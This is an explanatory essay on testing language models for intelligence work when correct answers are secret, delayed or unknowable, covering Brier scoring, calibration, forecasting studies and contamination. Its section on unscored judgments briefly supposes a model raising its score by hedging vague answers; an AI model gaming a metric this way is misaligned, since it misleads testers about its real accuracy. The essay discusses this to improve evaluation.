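# Testing language models when the correct answers are secret, delayed or not yet known

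## What a capability map needs and why the answers are missing

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a person types. Testers ask it questions and compare its answers with the correct ones, called the ground truth. The answers recorded for a particular test are its answer key, which can contain errors. For most public tests, the key is easy to get because the questions are exam papers, programming exercises or mathematics problems that somebody has already solved. Intelligence analysis and other work that deals with secrets or the future often have no key that testers could use.

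Suppose an analyst asks a model how many medium-range missiles a country has in storage. The model replies "about 140" and gives four sensible reasons. The analyst can check that the reasons are consistent and that the documents behind them exist, but she cannot count the missiles. Her readers are in the same position when she reports to them. *AI and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence and written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign government deliberate or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves, so they rely on a service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who relies on a model is delegating in turn, and she would like a record of how often that model has been right on similar questions.

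### The map and its boundary

A query type is a class of questions similar enough to score together. The probability that a model correctly answers a question of type q is p(q). A capability map is a table or function that estimates p(q) for every query type and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The capability boundary separates the query types for which p(q) reaches a chosen threshold, say 90 per cent, from those for which it falls short.

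An average score does not show where that line runs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Query type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Translate an intercepted message | 98% | 84% |
| Identify a vehicle from a description | 96% | 83% |
| Date a document from its contents | 92% | 82% |
| Estimate a country's missile stocks | 38% | 75% |

Both models average 81 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, an analyst can use model A for everything except missile stocks, but can't use model B for any of the four types of question. If the threshold is 70 per cent, which may be enough when a person checks each answer, the analyst can use model B for all four types, but still can't use model A for missile stocks. The average also weights each type of question equally. At a desk where seven in ten questions concern missile stocks and the rest are split evenly among the other three types,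 model A's average drops to 55 per cent and model B's only to 77.

Real models with similar averages usually differ less than these two. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with nearly the same overall accuracy on a large pool of public test questions, sorted by subject and by skill. The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 percentage points. When each pair's accuracy gaps were averaged across subjects, the median was 4.70 points and the largest was 8.46. The same measure is 18.5 for the two models in the invented table. Broad subject categories probably hide some of the variation that narrower query types would show.

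Each cell of the map also depends on what counts as a success. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and Saha, 2026) compares more than twenty models under two standards, success on at least one of five wordings of the same request and success on all five. For about half of the model pairs with nearly equal averages, the better model under one standard was the worse under the other. The lenient standard suits a programmer, who can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works. An analyst who gets five different missile counts can't tell which is right, so she needs the strict standard.

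The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a test that Chen and colleagues modelled on the routine of analysts who track computer attacks. The models had to sort 488 articles by relevance, follow leads through 55 web addresses, and draft a report on who was behind an attack and how confident the reader should be. Analysts judged the results. The models sorted articles adequately and did worse on the search, and at the drafting stage none handled complex attribution to a standard the analysts would accept. The boundary between what models can and can't do here has very likely moved, because those tested included some of the GPT-4 class, which are now old. Chen and colleagues could locate that boundary because the analysts who marked the results did this work themselves and had the material in front of them.

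Red teaming approaches the same problem by having people or programs search for inputs on which a system fails. A red team can prove that a failure exists, but because it seeks out failures, its results do not show how often the model fails on a given type of query.

### Four reasons an answer is missing

Each row of a capability map needs its own set of questions with checked answers, and getting enough of them is expensive. In intelligence work, a tester may not have those answers for four reasons.

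The answer may exist but be secret. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, gives the standard examples in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*: how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were and how far they could travel. Somebody in Moscow knew the answers to these questions. When an adversary holds the secret, an agency can build an answer key only from its own estimates, so the key will contain any errors in them. Treverton recalls that US intelligence treated Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons as a question of this sort and got it wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, a tester using a key based on those assessments would have marked a model down for answering that Iraq had no such weapons. When the analyst's own government holds the secret, the key may be sound, but the people who have it cannot share it with an outside tester or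 the company that built the model.

Some questions have no answer yet but will have one later. An example is whether a named head of government will still be in office on 31 December. Such a question has a resolution, meaning a set time and a rule for deciding the answer. The tester has to wait for that answer, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A tester can avoid the wait by asking about past events as if they had not happened yet, provided there is no leakage, meaning that no information from after the question date reaches the model.

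Using old questions with published answers avoids both secrecy and delay but risks contamination, meaning that the questions or their answers may have been in the model's training data. A model that has seen the answers before can score well by recall, which makes its score a poor guide to how it will do on a question with no published answer.

Other answers depend on an event or an experiment that may never take place. For example, only a real attack would show whether a country's air defences can stop forty missiles at once. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models can estimate such unknowns through a structured process like the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives judgements and refines them over several rounds. One of its examples is the probability that an adversary moves from reconnaissance to attack, for which no one can observe a true value. The paper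 therefore sets two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. The estimates must be accurate on similar tasks where the truth is observable, and they must move in the right direction when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. Agreement with independent experts counts in an estimator's favour, but disagreement does not rule it out, because experts can also be wrong. The first condition is the weak point, because someone has to judge whether the observable tasks are similar enough to the unobservable one, and that judgement can't be checked against a known answer.

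Prevention makes it even harder to tell whether a warning was correct. Treverton points out that if a government posts more guards because of a warning and no attack follows, the guards may have prevented it, the government may have been lucky, or the threat may never have been as serious as people thought. If the guards did prevent an attack, a tester who records only "no attack" will mark a good warning as a mistake.

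The last reason is that no fact settles the question at all.

### Puzzles and mysteries

In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish puzzles from mysteries, an idea they credit to Treverton. *Ergodicity* (2022), an article on Kay's website, describes a puzzle as completely specified, with one solution that all competent observers will accept once someone has found it. A mystery is incompletely specified, and the right course may not be obvious even after the event.

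*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary by C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), applies the distinction to military AI. A system that identifies enemy vehicles works on puzzles. An operator may be unsure of an identification at the time, but someone can in principle verify it and retrain the system if it was wrong, so a reliability score is meaningful. Pfaff argues that predictions of enemy intent and proposed plans are different because their truth "may remain contestable even after the fact". A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or work even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

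Treverton uses "mystery" more loosely than Kay and King do. For him, a mystery is a question whose answer depends on the future interaction of many factors, and some mysteries turn into puzzles. The September 11 hijackers' plan was a mystery until they boarded the aircraft; afterwards, investigators picked up their trail easily. A tester can treat a question like that as one whose answer arrives late. Only mysteries in Kay and King's sense never get an answer key.

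Questions about what somebody ought to do have no answer key, because events show only how the chosen course turned out, not how the others would have. *Ergodicity* compares the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 with Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. It does not conclude that Barack Obama decided well and Carter badly, since one may have been lucky and the other unlucky. A question that depends on a vague word, such as "Is the regime stable?", has no key until someone says what would count as instability. A question about a commander's intentions has no key while he has not made up his mind.

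A tester can often replace a vague question with a precise one. British weather forecasters, for example, take "it will rain" to mean that at least 0.1 millimetres will fall somewhere in the forecast area. The forecast can then be right or wrong, but it is of little help to someone deciding whether to move a wedding indoors. Kay similarly criticises the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting studies, for asking when US airport security will next screen 2.3 million travellers a day for three days running. Tetlock can score the answers, but Kay objects that such questions neglect the vaguer ones that decision-makers want answered.

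The complaint is fair, but precise questions are still useful. "Does the enemy intend to attack?" may have no answer key, while "Will at least two brigades cross the river before 1 June?" has one, and a commander would like to know the answer to both. A good record on river crossings is a reason to trust a model on river crossings, but extending that trust to questions of intent remains a judgement that nobody has scored. Pfaff would have commanders and staffs assess whether people and machines together perceive the situation accurately, produce plausible explanations and revise them after feedback. That is a sensible assessment for a headquarters to make, but it does not produce a figure for a capability map.

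### Scoring a probability

For many questions that do have answers, a model or an analyst gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. For N forecasts p and outcomes o, it is (1/N) Σ(p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

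*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes the debate in spring 2011 before the bin Laden raid. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was living in the compound at Abbottabad as high as 95 per cent. Most of those present said about 80, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Bin Laden was there, so the outcome is 1 and the team leader's score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04, Morell's 60 per cent scores 0.16, and 30 per cent scores 0.49. An estimate of 50 per cent would score 0.25 whether or not bin Laden was there. If he had not been there, the 95 per cent estimate would have scored 0.90 and the 30 per cent estimate 0.09.

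Squaring the error gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) and a worse score, 0.36, by claiming 95 per cent. But one event is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. The team leader had the best score on Abbottabad, and a reckless forecaster who always says 95 per cent would have had the same score.

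People disagree about how much such numbers mean. Friedman and Zeckhauser hold that a person can always express a degree of belief as a number, and that a range of estimates implies a single figure, so if 40 and 80 per cent seem equally plausible, the right number to act on is 60. Obama summed up the discussion by calling it a flip of a coin, and later complained in an interview that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser read the coin flip as an estimate of about 50 per cent. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay and King reject that reading and say he meant that he had to decide without knowing. The dispute matters less for testing than it seems to. Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a puzzle, so anyone's estimate could be scored after the raid, but whether to order the raid was a mystery, which cannot be scored on either view.

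Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and measuring it takes many forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of 20 events a 70 per cent chance. If 14 of them happen, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 happen, it is overconfident by 20 points, and an analyst who knows this can read its 70 as 50. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. A model that gives every event a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot learn from it which events to expect, and its Brier score is 0.21. A model that gives a 90 per cent chance to 30 of the events, of which 27 happen, and a 4 per cent chance to the other 70, of which 3 happen, is about as well calibrated and has a better Brier score of 0.06.

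A capability map is a set of probabilities, so it too needs calibration. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a function that comes close to a working map. The paper rates each question on 19 kinds of demand it places on whoever answers, then trains a program to predict from these ratings whether a given model will answer correctly. The program predicted well on questions like those it was trained on. But it learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so a map of this form needs an answer key before it can predict anything.

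### Generated reports at the CIA

The CIA already uses models for work of this kind. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Other outlets use stronger wording. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was "written without human involvement", though it later says only that this may be the first of its kind, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* repeats Politico's description of a "fully autonomous" report. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or mentions how anyone checked it. Ellis also said that AI would help draft key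 judgements but would not do the analysts' thinking for them, and Semafor quotes him as expecting AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The agency does not plan to wait for certainty, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said that a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

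In June 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay by Debora Pfaff (2026). Pfaff, who works at the National Intelligence University and writes in her own name, asks "How do we validate machine-sourced judgments?" and finds that current policy and tradecraft have no answer. She recommends marking which parts of a product came from AI, keeping audit logs, and reviewing cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. Such a review can begin only after someone discovers the mistake.

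The agencies rely heavily on checking human analysts' methods. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which grew out of efforts to make analysts show their work and guard against their own biases. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, also in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI tools can extend these checks by letting an analyst record every hypothesis and every doubt about a source in a log that others can search and audit. Such a log of how the model arrived at 140 missiles would help a reviewer find a bad step in the reasoning, but the reviewer would still not know how many missiles there are.

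## How intelligence agencies have scored their own forecasts

Intelligence services could check years of their own classified forecasts against events, but few do. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically assess how their estimates turned out. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not know how accurate their forecasts are.

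One exception is in Canada, where Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made between March 2005 and December 2011. They had to turn classified prose into questions with checked answers, and a tester needs to do the same before scoring a language model on such work.

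### From Canadian reports to an answer key

The study was possible because internal versions of the division's reports included a number beside each forecast. The analysts left these numbers out of the finished versions. In one forecast, edited to remove sensitive details, they called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In another, they paired "almost certain" with 9/10. Analysts could choose from nine values (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10), so nobody had to guess years later what a phrase had meant.

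The analysts also sorted their judgments into three kinds, and their managers made the final decision on each classification. An unconditional forecast is a prediction that something will or won't happen. A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens, Y is likely", and an explanatory judgment gives the probable cause of something past or present. Mandel and Barnes scored only the unconditional forecasts, and fewer of these remained after each later step.

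| Step | Judgments remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

Two subject experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had happened. Each marked a separate set of forecasts, and both marked another 50 as a check, agreeing on 90 per cent of them. The outcome was ambiguous for about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, usually because the forecast was imprecise and events had partly matched it. The experts marked these as partial occurrences, partial non-occurrences or unknown, and the main analysis excluded them.

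On the 1,514 forecasts that survived, the analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance, here 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not, lowered the score by 0.182, and calibration error raised it by 0.016. The analysts' forecasts therefore explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240), against about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

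Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, as events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted. Mandel and Barnes developed a correction that moves a forecast of 7.5 up to 9 and one of 9 up to 10, with matching changes at the low end. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, and they advise other agencies not to make their own forecasts more extreme without studying them first.

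The study also begins to show how accuracy varied with analysts' seniority and the difficulty of the forecast. When an event that happened is paired at random with one that did not, senior analysts had given the first a higher probability about 95 per cent of the time, and junior analysts about 91 per cent (counting ties as half). The figures were 97 per cent for easier forecasts and 91 per cent for harder ones.

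The main dispute is whether the questions were hard. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, reply that over half of the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many answers were nearly obvious. About 96 per cent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while Tetlock's experts had often forecast five years or more ahead. The experts who labelled 55 per cent of the questions "harder" did so after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things had looked.

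The 76 per cent figure doesn't resolve this objection, because variance measures how evenly outcomes divide between yes and no, not how hard they are to predict. Anyone could correctly forecast a list that is half near-certainties and half near-impossibilities, yet it has the highest possible variance. The Canadian result is good evidence that these analysts were reliable on the questions they chose to answer with a number, but weak evidence that they were better than Tetlock's experts, who answered different questions.

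### Questions written to resolve

A tester can avoid much of the Canadian coders' trouble by writing the questions first. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams forecast hundreds of events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, co-written by members of the winning team, reports that teams could use any mix of methods and that the best Brier score won. Tetlock and Mellers put the tournament's cost at $5 million a year.

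The intelligence agencies chose the questions. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives the example "Will North Korea launch a multi-stage missile before May 10th, 2014?" This question names an actor, an act that outsiders can observe, and a deadline. A forecast that "North Korea will remain provocative" names only the actor. Tetlock and Mellers mention a similar question about a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The word "fatal" makes that question easier to settle, because people can usually establish whether somebody died even if they disagree about what counts as a clash.

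This precision can make scores misleading. If two warships collide and nobody is killed, the answer is no, and a forecaster who gave a deadly clash a 40 per cent chance scores worse than one who gave it 2 per cent. Tetlock and Mellers admit that the first forecaster may have understood the situation better, since one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

Teams updated their forecasts while a question was open, and IARPA scored them over that whole period, which rewarded a team for being right early. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers, trained them to use base rates (how often similar events have happened before), put some into teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it called its top 2 per cent "superforecasters", and ForecastBench now uses superforecasters as a human baseline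 for language models. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts, across more than 200 questions.

### The claim of a 30 per cent lead over analysts

The project is best known for a claim that its forecasters were about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. The earliest known source is a column by David Ignatius in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. He cited a participant in the project, and wrote that its best forecasters had beaten the average analyst by about that margin, even though the analysts could read intercepted messages. By April 2014 The Washington Times (2014), relying on a report by the broadcaster NPR, was applying the figure to the top one per cent of some 3,000 ordinary people.

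These analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. This market used points instead of money. It drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

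People usually support the claim by citing a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's methods, say the study covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had a Brier score 34.7 per cent lower than the market's (roughly 0.15 against 0.23, where lower is more accurate). But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he must have had other figures or very early ones. Good Judgment says it does not know what he saw.

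The study also did not test superforecasters by themselves. Good Judgment has confirmed this, although a 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues had described the study as having a superforecaster-only pool. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", combined recent forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, weighted each person by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. A remark quoted in *AI Impacts' Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, apparently Tetlock's, more cautiously puts the lead over a market of professional analysts at "25 or 30 percent".

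The most damaging objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project used an elaborate formula, while the analysts had only a thinly traded market. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The formula therefore probably accounts for much of the gap, but nobody has published a test of it on the analysts' forecasts.

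technicalities and colleagues raise two further doubts. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results of many, which tends to flatter the winner, though the team replied that several others came within 2 per cent of it. The scoring rule may also have favoured the project. It averaged the daily scores for each question, so if an event happened on the first day, that day's forecast made up the whole score, while over 100 uneventful days the same forecast counted for one per cent. Forecasters could therefore gain by giving somewhat higher probabilities than they believed to events that might happen early. The project rewarded its volunteers by this rule, and the analysts' market used a different one.

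The market may also not have represented analysts at work very well. In the discussion under the review, Christian Ruhl notes that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the rouble. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, adds that the market's users were volunteers, made up a small part of the workforce, and were under far less pressure to justify themselves than people who write reports.

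On these questions, amateurs without access to secrets and analysts with access did about equally well when both groups used a prediction market. This may be due as much to the choice of questions as to the forecasters' abilities. News coverage is likely to help people forecast events that will later be reported in the news, and a tournament open to volunteers could not have asked how many missiles a country had in storage.

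### The words in Directive 203

Most intelligence reaches its readers in words, not in numeric forecasts like those the prediction market scored. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for expressing likelihood in words. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. The directive gives two sets of terms, strongly encourages analysts not to mix them, and assigns each pair of terms a range of probabilities. The last two columns of the table below show the Brier scores that each range allows.

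| Term | Alternative | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 0.90–0.98 | below 0.01 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 0.64–0.90 | up to 0.04 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 0.30–0.64 | 0.04–0.20 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 0.20–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 0.04–0.20 | 0.30–0.64 |
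| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | up to 0.04 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | below 0.01 | 0.90–0.98 |

The ranges are wide enough to affect whether an analyst or a model did better. Suppose an analyst writes "likely", a model gives a probability of 70 per cent, and the event happens. The model scores 0.09. The analyst did better than the model if she meant 78 per cent and worse if she meant 60, but readers can't tell from the report which she meant.

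A forecast that uses a phrase outside the list is even harder to score, because someone must first decide what probability the phrase meant. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant poor odds, about 30 per cent, but Kennedy took it as encouragement. The invasion failed, so the forecast would score 0.09 if read as 30 per cent and 0.49 if read as 70 per cent.

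A forecast needs a clearly defined event as well as a numerical probability, since nobody can score "an 80 per cent chance that tensions will rise". The directive calls for analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of a development because "Clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available." It requires agencies to review their reports against its standards, but it does not require anyone to record what happened and compute a score.

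In practice, analysts seem to follow the rules loosely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and proposes replacing its seven ranges with four. Analysts might use these more often, but wider ranges would make the scores even less exact. Analysts also have reasons to stay vague. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies used the prediction market so little. Its forecasts appeared in perhaps 10 to 20 finished reports in its lifetime. More than half of them mentioned a lack of interest in probability estimates. Many analysts also reportedly worry that managers would hold such estimates against them.

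When an intelligence report gives no numerical probabilities, testers can ask readers to estimate the probabilities it implies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, did this for 41 reports. If the readers' estimates cluster, their average fairly represents the report, but if they scatter widely, the report made no meaningful forecast. The prediction market was more accurate than the reports. In a commentary, Mandel objects that the five readers' own forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they attributed to the reports. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the results may reflect the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

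### Judgments that never get a score

The final dataset excludes 61 per cent of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports. Some of these were not forecasts, such as an explanation of why a past coup failed. Excluding forecasts that analysts worded too vaguely to score is a bigger worry, because people are likely to be vague when they are unsure.

Suppose a hypothetical agency makes 100 forecasts. It words 60 clearly, and 95 per cent of those prove right. It words the other 40 vaguely, and 60 per cent of those would have proved right if worded clearly. If the agency scores only the clear forecasts, it will publish an accuracy of 95 per cent, when the figure for all 100 is 81 per cent. If it then promotes analysts by their scores, they can raise their scores by being vague about the hard cases. Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to minimise the risk of being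 wrong, but scoring only clear forecasts rewards them for doing so.

Mandel and Barnes checked whether excluding some forecasts had affected their results. Counting partial non-occurrences as 0.25, unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial occurrences as 0.75 raised the mean Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. Treating forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent gave 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the assumptions are lenient. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.16 if the outcome counts as 0.5, but would have scored 0.81 if the event had clearly failed to happen.

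Even with more data, coders in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) could use only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, or 56 per cent. A tester who scores a language model in the same way should report the share of answers that were too vague to mark alongside the accuracy of the rest, because a model could otherwise improve its score by hedging.

### Warnings that change the outcome

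A government may prevent an attack because it believed the warning, as in Treverton's example of the extra guards. This can have a large effect on a forecaster's record. Suppose an analyst issues 100 warnings, each correctly giving an 80 per cent chance of an attack, so that 80 attacks would follow if nobody acted. Her government acts on half of the warnings, chosen at random, and prevents three in four of the attacks that would have followed them. About 50 attacks then occur instead of 80.

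| | Warnings | Attacks if nobody acts | Attacks that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Government does nothing | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 50 |

Suppose an analyst gives 100 warnings, each putting the chance of an attack at 80 per cent. If nobody acted, 80 attacks would happen, but her warnings lead to action that stops 30 of them. Her Brier score is the average of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each attack that happens and 0.8² = 0.64 for each that doesn't. Had nobody acted, it would have been 0.16. With 50 attacks and 50 quiet outcomes it is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50 per cent every time. She also looks overconfident by 30 points. A manager who lowered her warnings from 80 to 50 per cent, in the way Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts, would weaken warnings that had been right and had stopped 30 attacks.

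The effect is probably small in the Canadian data, because Canada alone can rarely change events in the Middle East or Africa. It would matter more for warnings to the US government, or for a model whose alerts a military headquarters acts on.

Scoring only the warnings that the government ignored would give an accurate result in the invented example, where 40 of those 50 came true, because the government chose at random which warnings to act on. A real government acts on the warnings it finds most convincing, so the tester would be scoring mostly the weaker ones. The analyst could instead write what she means, that an attack is 80 per cent likely if nobody reinforces the border. That is a better forecast, but nobody can score it once the government sends troops, because its condition is no longer met. Conditional forecasts like this made up 15 per cent of the judgments in the Canadian reports,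 and Mandel and Barnes scored none of them.

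## Training exercises and published reports as substitutes for classified answers

A tester who cannot see classified files can invent a case and write its solution in advance. Trainers already do this for human analysts. They write a set of fictional field reports, hide a plot in some, fill the rest with distractions, and keep the solution for marking. At Virginia Tech, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave language models three such exercises in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*.

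| Exercise | Relevant reports | Irrelevant reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Crescent | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Atlantic Storm | 65 | 46 | 111 |
| Manpad | 21 | 29 | 50 |

In Sign of the Crescent, al-Qaeda plans three simultaneous attacks involving a container ship bound for Boston, a passenger train bound for Atlanta and the New York Stock Exchange. One man finances and directs all three under a false name. In a typical report, a Middle East expert who works at the Pentagon leaves home for a hardware shop in April 2003 and disappears. The solver must decide whether the expert has anything to do with the plot.

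### Stated facts and inferred ones

The explicit ground truth is the part of each solution that only repeats what a single report states, for example that police found traces of radiation in two men's truck. The implicit ground truth is what a solver has to infer from several reports together, such as the presence of a radioactive bomb aboard the ship. For Sign of the Crescent and Atlantic Storm, Yousuf and colleagues removed the explicit facts from the solution charts by hand and compared the models' accounts with what remained.

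Without that step, a model could have scored well just by summarising. The five models in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2) summarised well but inferred badly. They listed the people and places connected with the ship but never guessed that its cargo might be dangerous. In a smaller test, models that read about two people with similar names suggested a link between them, but missed it when the researchers added two more people.

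This failure was hard to measure. One common measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that an answer shares with the solution. A model's answer to Atlantic Storm scored 0.23 against the solution to Sign of the Crescent, the same score as GPT-4's answer to Sign of the Crescent. Both exercises are full of terrorists, aliases and explosives, so an answer about the wrong plot shares many words with the right answer. BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as words, was no better, scoring the Atlantic Storm answer 0.81 against the Atlantic Storm solution and 0.79 against random text.

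Yousuf and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the accounts from 1 to 7. For Manpad, it gave their most elaborate system only 1 for relevance and 1 for coverage, but 4 for thoughtfulness.

Sorting the reports is easier to score, because each one is either relevant or not. Precision (P) is the share of the reports a model marks as relevant that are relevant, and recall (R) is the share of the relevant reports that it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The best F1 scores, from systems that gave the model a memory and a search tool, were 0.81 for Sign of the Crescent, 0.80 for Atlantic Storm and 0.65 for Manpad. But if the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, marking every report as relevant would have scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.59.

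A better way to mark such exercises is to ask many narrow questions about each answer. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, a plan earns credit for mentioning that the President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast, which the exercise papers state outright. In another exercise, a plan loses credit if it treats a link to an Iranian proxy as confirmed, because the papers give it only as a moderate-confidence assessment. Harder items check whether the parts of a plan fit together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (2026) wrote a plan that asked whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but did not connect the question to the decision that depended on it. This single example does not show how often the model makes that mistake.

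### Solutions that anyone can read

The Virginia Tech exercises are popular in training courses and analytics competitions, so their solutions have circulated for years. The article by Yousuf and colleagues includes a written solution to Sign of the Crescent that names the plotters, the ship and the train. A model trained on that article could repeat it, so contamination could explain a 2026 model's success on the exercise.

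Few results have been published for newer models. Yousuf and colleagues report "substantial improvement" in preliminary tests of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, but they give no figures. In *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (2024), GPT-4o worked on Sign of the Crescent using notes that the researchers had built from the solution. This tests whether good notes help a model, not whether it can solve the case unaided. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compares models with people on a different set of ten documents, but the people were crowd workers with no training in analysis, so outperforming them would not show that a model is as good as an analyst.

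The GPT-4o study describes Sign of the Crescent as having 40 documents, 23 of them relevant, while Yousuf and colleagues report 41, with 25 relevant. Scores for sorting relevant documents from irrelevant ones would therefore not be strictly comparable between the two studies.

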